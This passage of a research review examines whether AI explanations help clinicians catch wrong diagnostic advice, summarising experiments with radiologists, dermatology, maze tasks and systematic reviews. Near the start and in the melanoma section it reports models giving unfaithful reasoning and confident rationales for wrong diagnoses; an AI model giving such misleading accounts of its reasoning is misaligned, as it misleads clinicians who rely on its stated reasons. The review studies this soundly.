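In another test, researchers cut the model's reasoning short or change a fact in it, then make the model answer from the altered version. If the answer stays the same after they delete all the reasoning, the reasoning was not necessary for that answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret when they change a fact. If they replace "heart rate 115" with "heart rate 70" and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored its own reasoning, or it may have used the correct value from the case. The test doesn't apply to reasons that follow the answer, since changing them can't affect it.

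Lack and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), as evidence that reasoning text is not always faithful. They add that researchers still dispute whether the written steps correspond at all to the process that produced the answer. A good result on a hint test would not settle this, because the test covers only the influence the researchers planted. A model might reliably mention the family doctor's opinion but never mention that the patient's age also affected its answer.

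A hospital can run the hint test without access to the model's internals. If the vendor allows invented cases, staff could add a misleading referral line to old records and check whether the advice changes and whether the model's stated reasons include the line.

### An experiment with radiologists

Even an unfaithful rationale might help a doctor decide. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a preregistered experiment with 101 US radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. The radiologists all diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

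Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without advice, and each of the others received advice in a different format from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images. The standard output gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each. The step-by-step output gave one diagnosis with detailed reasoning. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

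| | No advice | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | | 75% | 65% for its first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, in points above the group without advice | | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed the model when it was right | | 81.2% to 90.1% | 75.0% to 87.7% | 90.8% to 94.0% |
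| Followed the model when it was wrong | | 25.0% to 30.6% | 63.3% to 80.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last two rows cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the differential diagnosis, they refer to the first diagnosis on the list.

Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that clearly improved on no advice. It also beat the standard output by 7.2 points, but the interval (0.3 to 14.2) nearly includes zero, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group must have scored below 80% and the group without advice below 68%.

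Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time, which is within the range for the standard output, so the experiment gives no sign that the additional reasoning helped them reject wrong diagnoses. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, warned in a press release that short answers can foster misplaced confidence, but the standard output did not foster more of it than step-by-step reasoning did.

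Correct advice accounts for at least 5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step output was correct in 16 of the 20 cases, and radiologists followed it at least 90.8% of the time in those cases, which contributed at least 72.6 points to their accuracy. The standard output was correct in 15 cases, and radiologists followed it at most 90.1% of the time in those cases, which contributed at most 67.6 points. The difference is partly because asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the radiologists one more correct diagnosis to follow.

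The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the quality of the advice. The step-by-step group still did better than the standard group in a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The researchers also ran an analysis limited to cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the standard output, but the reasoning had no significant effect. They noted that this comparison leaves out cases in which advice may have made a larger difference.

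The two groups also received wrong advice on different numbers of cases, four with step-by-step reasoning and five with the standard output. If the four cases were especially hard, the comparison could hide a real improvement in error detection. Testing this would require a larger set of deliberately wrong diagnoses, the same in every explanation format.

#### Why the list of five did badly

Radiologists who saw the differential diagnosis followed a wrong first suggestion at least twice as often as the other groups followed wrong advice. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

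Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. This could explain the results in cases where the list omitted the correct diagnosis. But in three of the seven cases where the model's first suggestion was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Doctors did not have to think of it themselves, so the order of the list may also have influenced them. The list's seven errors may also have been more believable than the errors in the other formats.

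Radiologists in all three groups with advice rated it about equally helpful, even though those with the list followed wrong advice most often.

### Deference to reasoning text

Lack and colleagues, who present an argument rather than an experiment, are much more pessimistic about showing reasoning to users. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make software look like something that thinks, so people can imagine handing a judgement over to it. Whether people do so depends on whether they also believe the software knows more than they do. According to the paper, the wording of the reasoning and computers' reputation for objectivity encourage this belief without good evidence. Lack and colleagues would discourage asking models to give users reasons, though they accept that reasoning can make a model's answers more accurate.

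The radiology experiment doesn't confirm that seeing a model's reasoning makes doctors follow wrong advice more often, at least for radiologists looking at images they know how to read. The evidence from people with less expertise is more worrying.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from ordinary moles in 12 photographs. An image model gave each person 10 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see only the model's prediction and confidence, or to see an explanation as well. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with their judgements without AI.

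| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made both right and wrong advice more persuasive. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. They would therefore raise average accuracy if the AI was wrong less than about 42% of the time, but they would also make its errors harder to reject.

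These explanations could not have been faithful, because GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received each diagnosis from a separate image model and had no access to that model's calculation. Its explanations supported the diagnosis even when it was wrong. For one harmless mole, the explanation listed a mismatch between the mole's two halves as one sign of melanoma.

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's explanations rarely described signs of disease that were absent. More often they described signs that were only partly present or hard to see. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated the written explanations as poor, lay people relied on those explanations more than on heatmaps or similar images. The researchers acknowledged that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might have misled people less.

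#### Whether physicians resist wrong reasons

In the same study, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever type of explanation came with it. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports the study's lead author's suggestion that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch bad explanations.

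The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without affecting the score.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they got at least one image right when the AI was right, but none when it was wrong. More of the students than the physicians were deferential, which suggests that expertise offers some protection. But the measure can't fully separate deference from ignorance, since a student who doesn't know the disease would also fail whenever the AI did. When physicians saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, the share who were deferential rose most with written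 explanations, by 19 points.

The written explanations did not make the physicians more accurate than a bare prediction did. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the explanations and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations may have helped physicians recognise when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

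Radiologists may differ among themselves in the same way. *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a blog post by the company RT Medical, describes a South Korean study in which well-written reasons for wrong diagnoses swayed readers who did not specialize in that type of scan, while specialists resisted.

### Checking the reasons against the record

The best defence of written explanations is that a doctor can check the facts they state about the patient, even if the explanations aren't faithful to how the model reached its answer. If the explanation for recommending a scan is that the patient's calf is swollen, the doctor can examine the calf. A coloured patch on an X-ray doesn't give the doctor a statement to check in this way.

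Spitzer and colleagues published an example of what such checking can achieve. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in her liver and abnormal bone in her spine. Surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye.

The step-by-step output gave the correct diagnosis but listed the operation under the heading "Pathological Confirmation". The case description contained no pathology result, only the fact that surgeons had taken tissue, so a doctor who compared the two would see that the diagnosis was still unconfirmed. The output also gave its diagnosis before its reasons, so despite its label it reads as a justification rather than the reasoning that led to the answer.

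The differential diagnosis for the same patient contained a more dangerous error. It listed metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma of the eye among its five suggestions. The comments correctly mentioned the masses in the eye socket and the liver, and a doctor could have confirmed both. But they left out the years of blindness, a clue that the disease might have begun in the eye. To notice the omission, a doctor would have had to read the case herself, because checking only what the comments mentioned would not have revealed it.

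Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent output can omit critical alternatives, build on false premises or convey unjustified certainty. Whether checking works depends on which of these has happened:

| Error | What a doctor finds by checking the stated reasons |
|---|---|
| An invented finding or a wrong laboratory value | A conflict with the record |
| A test reported as a result before the result exists | A conflict with the record |
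| A doubtful sign described as definite, such as an irregular border | Possibly nothing, unless she can judge the sign herself |
| True findings that don't support the diagnosis | Nothing in the record, but perhaps a conflict with her medical knowledge |
| A finding or diagnosis left out | Nothing |
| An undisclosed influence, such as the referring doctor's guess | Nothing, because the stated reasons may all be true |

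Checking the model's reason against the record also cannot reveal an error in the record itself. If a nurse has entered another patient's potassium result, a reason based on that result will still match the record.

Checking an explanation helps only if it also changes the doctor's decision. In the radiology experiment, every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group came with an incorrect explanation, yet the radiologists followed 30.4% of those wrong diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it more than 90% of the time whether or not the explanation was correct. They seem to have relied mainly on their own reading of the case and given little weight to the quality of the explanation. This was probably sensible, because rejecting every diagnosis with a flawed explanation would have meant rejecting some correct ones.

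Some clinicians notice that an explanation conflicts with medical knowledge but still trust the software. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which the explanations sometimes contradicted known medical facts. Some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". Such deference could lead clinicians to accept an error even after their own check had found it. Many other participants did not notice when two explanations prioritized opposite features.

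The radiologists also had an unusually easy record to check and no time limit. Each description was shorter than most of the explanations. A hospital patient may have years of notes, so confirming even one sentence, such as "no previous history of clots", can mean searching all of them.

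## Explanations designed to make clinicians check the advice

A doctor who would have to search years of notes to confirm one sentence may prefer to work out the case herself, or accept the advice unchecked. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people make this choice by weighing effort against benefit. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the advice clearly easier than solving the case unaided.

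The time a check takes matters more when a tool is usually right. Suppose the tool is wrong about one patient in 20. If a check takes two minutes, a clinician who checks everything spends 40 minutes for each wrong recommendation she sees. With a ten-second check, she spends a little over three minutes.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 lay people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw a highlighted path to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

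The highlighted path had no detectable effect on overreliance in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but worked no better than the suggestion alone. A bonus of 50 cents for correct answers, instead of one cent, also reduced overreliance, which fits the idea that people check more when they have more to gain.

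In a small exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. Few hospital tools could copy this design, because software that can detect an illegal step could correct its answer instead of highlighting the error.

These results are good evidence about mazes, where a valid path proves the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used flawless explanations and acknowledged that their findings might not carry over to medicine or to explanations that highlight patches of an image.

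Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) reached a similar view from published experiments. They listed 29 comparisons and judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either could alone. In the other 24, the pair either did not do this or also did it without explanations. But they classified experiments whose results were already known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a new test would be. Only one of the 29 tasks was medical, and it was among the 24.

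They also argued that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, as long as the explanation lets the user confirm the answer.

### A heatmap, a similar case and a laboratory value

When applied to medicine, the account leads to different conclusions for different explanations. The last row of the table is about advice that a patient's haemoglobin is below her hospital's transfusion threshold of 70 g/l.

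| Explanation | What a clinician can check quickly | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap with colour over a cloudy patch of lung | Whether the colour lies on the lung | Whether the patch is pneumonia |
| X-ray of a past patient with confirmed pneumonia | Whether the two images look alike | Whether this patient has the same disease |
| "Haemoglobin 65 g/l, this morning" | Whether the record contains this value | Whether the sample was hers, and whether a transfusion would help her |

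How much an explanation helps a clinician check advice depends on how much of the claim it settles. The laboratory value is the example most like the path through the maze. In a similar example from Fok and Weld, a passage quoted from a trusted source states where somebody was born, which settles the question. But if the software quotes the same haemoglobin value to support a diagnosis of a bleeding ulcer, the clinician still has to do nearly all the diagnostic work.

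To check a heatmap, a clinician usually has to judge whether the highlighted area is abnormal, which is the same task as reading the image, unless the hard part is finding the area, as with small lung lesions. If the heatmap highlights an artefact outside the lung, the clinician has reason to doubt the advice, but it may still be right for the wrong reason. She then has to read the X-ray from the beginning, so the warning saves her no time.

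Checking the explanation instead of the patient has its own risk. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a chest X-ray study, sorts explanations into four types according to whether the advice is right and how correct three radiologists judged the explanation to be:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right advice | Confusing | Convincing |

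A clinician who accepts advice whenever its explanation looks sound will do well with revealing and convincing explanations and badly with the other two types. Making explanations easier to check helps her only if most of them are revealing or convincing.

### Similar cases and opposing arguments

Trials of explanations that show similar cases are hard to interpret from their headline figures. In one imaging study described by Ud Din and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations. That figure combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so the examples may have made all advice more persuasive, as similar images did for lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

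The clinicians' study may deserve more credit, because Ud Din and colleagues count it as one of only two imaging studies with a positive result on safety. They attribute these results to designs meant to prevent uncritical acceptance. One was "frictional", meaning that the interface deliberately makes accepting the advice take more effort. The other used "judicial" explanations, which argue for two different diagnoses as opposing lawyers would. The review gives the direction of the safety effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how many errors either design would prevent.

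Explanations that compare the possible answers could help by making advice easier to check. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits in which the user must find the nearest one. The path to the recommended exit isn't enough to check the advice, because the user has to compare it with the paths to the other two. Diagnosis is often similar. Breathlessness and a cloudy X-ray fit both pneumonia and heart failure, so an explanation that lists only those findings doesn't show which is more likely. A clinician who sees the strongest evidence for each can look for findings that distinguish them, such as a fever or swollen ankles.

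Naming alternatives is not enough to keep clinicians from being misled. GPT-4 gave radiologists a list of five diagnoses, and its wrong first suggestions still misled them. But that list was ranked and had only a short comment on each diagnosis, whereas a judicial design presents a full case for both sides.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a more selective version, in which users saw an argument against the AI's suggestion only when they rated their trust above 8 out of 10. This reduced overreliance in almost all the settings tested. Users also made fewer errors overall, counting both wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected, so they did not simply become more suspicious. A hospital using this design would need an up-to-date measure of each clinician's trust, and asking for it would add another interruption.

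### Judging before seeing the advice

An interface can also delay the advice or make users commit to their own answer before seeing it. Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing* because they make people think before they can accept the advice.

The best-known test, by Buçinca and colleagues, used a task about the nutritional content of food. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but also right ones. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose an interface based on staff preference might therefore choose a less safe one.

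Committing to an answer first doesn't ensure that people read the explanation that follows. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had 283 lay people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling readers to choose the opposite of the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

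The result makes participants seem more careless than they were, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. Across all cases, they spent roughly half as long on the suggestion when it matched their own answer.

Asking clinicians for their judgement before showing them the AI's can protect a correct first diagnosis from bad advice. But it does little when they make the same mistake as the AI, because the agreement gives them no reason to look again. The overlap between clinicians' errors and the AI's in the melanoma study suggests that such cases may be common.

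### Counterfactuals on the screen

A counterfactual explanation on a hospital screen might read "the alarm would not have sounded if lactate had been below 2". *Imaginative Thought* reports that at least several hundred algorithms generate such statements. Far fewer experiments have tested whether the statements help people reject wrong advice.

If explanations help by making advice easier to check, a counterfactual is useful when the clinician doubts the value it refers to. If the alarm depends on one lactate result and she suspects that someone mishandled the sample, she can repeat the test. If she trusts the result, she learns how the model behaves but gets no new evidence about the patient.

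*GANterfactual* tested counterfactual X-rays on people without medical training. These are X-rays altered so that they would have received a different diagnosis. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues report that 118 participants saw either these images or one of two kinds of heatmap. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, none of which measures error detection. Ud Din and colleagues praise the study's rigour and include it in their evidence on clinicians, though they note that the participants were not experts.

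*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured people's behaviour instead of their reported trust. It compared counterfactual explanations that named a single alternative value with ones that gave a range. Only the ranges significantly increased people's reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, though greater reliance is not evidence that people detect errors better. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key facts about the case.

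The evidence from clinicians on these explanations is mainly opinion. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* describes interviews by Naiseh and colleagues with 16 physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. The participants saw five types of explanation, including counterfactuals, and were generally favourable but remained sceptical.

### Stated uncertainty

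A confidence score takes almost no time to read. It can help a clinician decide which recommendations to check, though it can't show that a particular one is wrong. If a tool is well calibrated, about one in ten of its recommendations at 90% confidence will be wrong, compared with four in ten at 60%. The chest X-ray tests on new hospitals support this use, because the network's confidence separated true from false alarms better than its heatmaps did.

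The melanoma experiment showed that clinicians don't always use the information. In the breast cancer experiment in Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak's *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a confidence score worked better without tumour maps. This suggests that the maps hindered clinicians, but not that the score itself prevented errors.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or statements of uncertainty. It reports that 38 of these 53 found better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led users to infer more certainty than the AI had. Some studies found both benefits and harms.

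### Advice split by data source

Many clinical tools combine an image with the patient's record. Showing what each source suggests on its own seems like an easy check, because a clinician can see at a glance whether the two conflict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on used cars.

The participants were 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed a used car but did not do so professionally. Each decided whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, using photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 60. Two groups saw only the model's overall verdict, and the other two also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details. One group of each pair also received written reasons.

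| | Correct decisions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Split verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.3% |
| Overall verdict with reasons | 63.9% | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| Split verdicts with reasons | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

Mishra and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of correct decisions. Written reasons raised that share by 2.1 percentage points with the overall verdict and 3.8 points with split verdicts. The reasons did not help participants catch errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was right about 75% of the cars, and every group would have done better by always agreeing with it, so persuading participants to agree more often was enough to raise accuracy.

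Splitting the verdict made participants worse at detecting errors. They overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, down from 41.9%. The drop came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed, where the rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. It barely changed when the verdicts visibly conflicted. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct, but participants apparently took it as confirmation.

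A clinician could make the same mistake with a tool that finds pneumonia in both the X-ray and the notes. If one model produced both assessments, they are not independent and may share its errors. In a real tool, agreement might be a better sign of a correct answer than it was in this study, and clinicians could learn from experience how far to trust it. The participants could not learn this because nobody told them which answers were correct. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict and explaining the conflict, but they have not tested this.

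### What checking costs

In the student experiment, people spent about four times as long on suggestions with a written explanation as on those with none, and about three times as long on those with a bar chart. Seconds matter less for a cancer diagnosis than for a suspected stroke, where a forced delay could do more harm than the errors it prevents. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites research on clinical decisions in which explanations helped with ambiguous cases and supported less experienced staff, but also took extra effort and risked confirming what users already believed.

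The loss of right advice is easier to overlook. If a tool chooses between two diagnoses and is right 80% of the time, a design that lowers acceptance of right advice by one percentage point must raise rejection of wrong advice by four points to keep overall accuracy the same. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the required increase is 19 points. A hospital may still accept this trade-off if the design prevents missed cancers but leads to a few unnecessary scans.

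Fok and Weld question whether accepting wrong advice is always inappropriate. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They consider deferring to the AI the right strategy when the person is unsure, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Making clinicians check every recommendation from a tool that accurate would waste their time and probably add errors. Such checks might have been worthwhile for the biased models in the Michigan experiment, but clinicians don't know in advance which kind of tool they are using.

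## What clinicians report, and what they do in hospitals

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are much easier to collect than evidence about their errors, because researchers can use a questionnaire. These opinions matter, since staff may refuse to use a tool they dislike. But doctors can't report the times they accepted wrong advice without noticing.

### What clinicians want explained

Clinicians particularly want an explanation when the AI disagrees with them. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview research, describes their frustration with results that contradicted their judgement and came without reasons. "How does it know?" one asked. Others were less concerned, since doctors often can't fully explain their own diagnoses either.

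A clinician who reads explanations only when she disagrees with the AI will miss the mistakes they both make, although it is reasonable to want reasons for a disagreement.

Clinicians also differ about what needs explaining. According to *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a scoping review, participants in two studies were interested in the output but not in the model. "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works," said one resident physician. Clinicians interviewed for *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* wanted to see the variables, criteria and cut-offs behind a result. One wondered why a cut-off might be "15 and not 20". Developers could give their reason for choosing a threshold in ordinary documentation, since a SHAP score can't show it.

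Some participants in the scoping review's studies worried that clinicians, especially novices, might follow a recommendation without considering whether it suited the patient. The worry is justified, but training only junior staff to resist wrong advice would be a mistake, because in the melanoma study the 15 most accurate clinicians made more errors with explained advice than they did alone.

### Ten studies of trust

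*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* is a systematic review by Martin McKee and the critics of the melanoma study, Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler. They searched the literature in March 2023, screened 778 records and found 10 studies that had measured practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no effect in three, and could either raise or lower it in two. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be moderate or higher in all ten.

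Six of the ten studies used only questionnaires, two used only interviews, and two used both. All ten measured "cognition-based" trust, a reasoned judgement about whether the tool is clear and competent. Two also considered "affect-based" trust, which comes from feelings and past experience. Some researchers asked about the tool, some about clinicians' intention to use it, and some about clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, so the studies were not really measuring the same thing.

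The five positive results are weaker evidence than they may appear. The largest came from a survey of 295 physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan. Those who found an AI's results more explainable were also more inclined to trust and use it, but physicians who already liked the tool may have rated it well on all of these measures. In another study, researchers asked pathology specialists whether the explanations had increased their trust, and 70% said they had. A third report did not make clear how many clinicians took part or how the researchers measured trust.

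The three null results are no stronger as a group. One came from a two-physician study intended mainly to develop a way of measuring trust. Another study used 13 radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust and found that it was unrelated to their accuracy, which is weak evidence about the effect of explanations.

The two studies with varied results are the most useful because Naiseh and colleagues looked for both too much trust and too little. In the first, interviews with cancer-drug prescribers, some participants skipped the explanations because they weren't interested, didn't want to delay the decision, or found the text repetitive or irrelevant. Others misunderstood the explanations or read them only to confirm what they already thought.

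The second study tested four types of explanation with 41 practitioners, who found counterfactuals and similar cases easiest to understand. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. This result would be expected if explanations made all advice more persuasive, whether or not it was correct. Several participants said they would be reluctant to use the tool at all because some of its decisions took too much effort to understand. The same tool could therefore lead some clinicians to rely on it too much and others to avoid it.

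Rosenbacke and colleagues noted that none of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate. Without that, it is unclear whether a higher trust score is an improvement. More trust might be welcome for a tool that is right 95% of the time, but dangerous for the biased models in the Michigan experiment.

Later research still depends heavily on what clinicians say about themselves. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those used self-reports.

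### Fifty-one studies of medical images

Ud Din and colleagues searched for research published up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations for medical images. Twenty-three of them appeared in 2025. At the last stage of selection, they rejected 90 other papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

The studies had 861 participants in total, but a median of only 10 each. The largest group was the 118 people without medical training who saw the altered X-rays in *GANterfactual*, so at most 743 participants were clinicians.

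The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. These ratings add up to 52, one more than the number of studies. Their four categories of study design (20, 15, 14 and 3) also add up to 52, so the reviewers may have counted one study twice. Either way, about 60% of the studies are at high risk. The ratings partly reflect study size, because the reviewers rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk, however well it was designed.

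The table shows the direction of the results in studies that used a dedicated measure of each outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results are best for usefulness, which researchers mostly measured through clinicians' ratings, and worst for safety, which requires telling right advice from wrong. Clinicians can rate an explanation highly even if it does little to help them detect errors. In one survey, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest X-rays highly for understandability and trust. But when Chapagai and colleagues tested such heatmaps at several hospitals, the heatmaps added nothing useful to the network's confidence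 score for distinguishing false alarms from correct ones.

A fall in trust isn't always bad, either. Ten radiologists who saw attribution maps for prostate MRI scans reported low trust in them, mainly because the maps located lesions inaccurately. If the maps were inaccurate, the radiologists were right to distrust them, but the table lists their response as negative. In a companion study, such maps did not help radiologists detect lesions. Seven radiologists in a different prostate study responded much better to explanations based on named medical concepts. This fits the view that the type of explanation matters, though the groups were tiny and the study designs differed.

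#### The count of better decisions

In the review, 23 of the 34 results for decisions were positive. However, the reviewers accepted comparisons with either clinicians who had unexplained AI advice or clinicians who had no AI. A study that compared against clinicians with no AI could therefore count as positive because the advice helped, even if the explanation didn't.

For example, Ud Din and colleagues list the neurosurgeon study among the positive results, although nearly all of the improvement came with the AI's prediction alone. Elsewhere in the review, they cite the same study as evidence that heatmaps contribute little. The number of studies in which explanations improved decisions must be lower than 23, but the published counts don't show how much lower.

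The total of 34 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the review. The reviewers sorted all 51 studies by how close they came to clinical use. In 8 of them, specialists inspected explanations without making diagnoses, and in another 13, researchers used questionnaires without measuring behaviour. That leaves 30 studies that could have observed decisions, so at least 4 of the 34 results must come from studies that, by the reviewers' own description, did not observe them.

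#### Six studies of safety

The evidence on safety is more relevant but very limited. The six studies had 86 participants between them. Cabitza led both studies with positive results, which tested the frictional and judicial designs on 16 and 10 participants respectively. Independent teams would need to replicate these results before hospitals could rely on them.

The mammography experiment on overreliance had 92 radiologists, more than the six studies combined. The reviewers discuss it but leave it out of their count because the researchers had made the explanations by hand. Adding its result would raise the number of studies without a safety effect from one to two.

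One of the two negative results comes from Bergomi and colleagues, whose *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation creates unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong. The clinicians in the study preferred SHAP to the alternatives in 58% of cases. A hospital might reasonably use that result to choose a display that staff will accept, but it doesn't show which display would best help them reject bad advice.

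### Understanding, as reported and as tested

Another weakness of ratings of understanding is that people who have misunderstood an explanation may be sure they understand it. Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the machine*, studied how 27 clinicians interpreted AI analyses that checked retinal scans for eye damage caused by cancer drugs. The clinicians were ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists. A researcher interviewed each of them, introduced basic AI concepts, and presented realistic cases with different kinds of AI output.

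Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians' understanding varied considerably across six types of output, and that they often understood less than they thought. This casts doubt on many of the table's 25 positive results for understanding, because researchers commonly measured understanding by asking clinicians to rate how clear an explanation was.

Researchers can test understanding better by asking a question with a right answer. For example, a researcher could show a doctor a Grad-CAM heatmap with red over one patch of lung and ask what the network would predict if that patch were clear. The correct answer is that the heatmap doesn't show this. A doctor who confidently answers "no pneumonia" has misunderstood the heatmap, though she might still rate it five out of five for clarity.

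In the same study, explanations raised clinicians' trust when the AI's output agreed with expert opinion. When a case was complex and the AI was wrong, explanations lowered experienced clinicians' trust, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. So explanations can sometimes move trust in the right direction. But the clinicians were rating their trust in an interview, and the study doesn't establish that they would have rejected the wrong advice while treating a patient.

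Many panels that rate explanations are even smaller. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven items, with average scores between 3.60 and 4.60. If one clinician changed an answer by one point, that item's average would move by 0.2. The researchers warned against treating the scores as evidence of clinical benefit.

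### A heatmap in the emergency department

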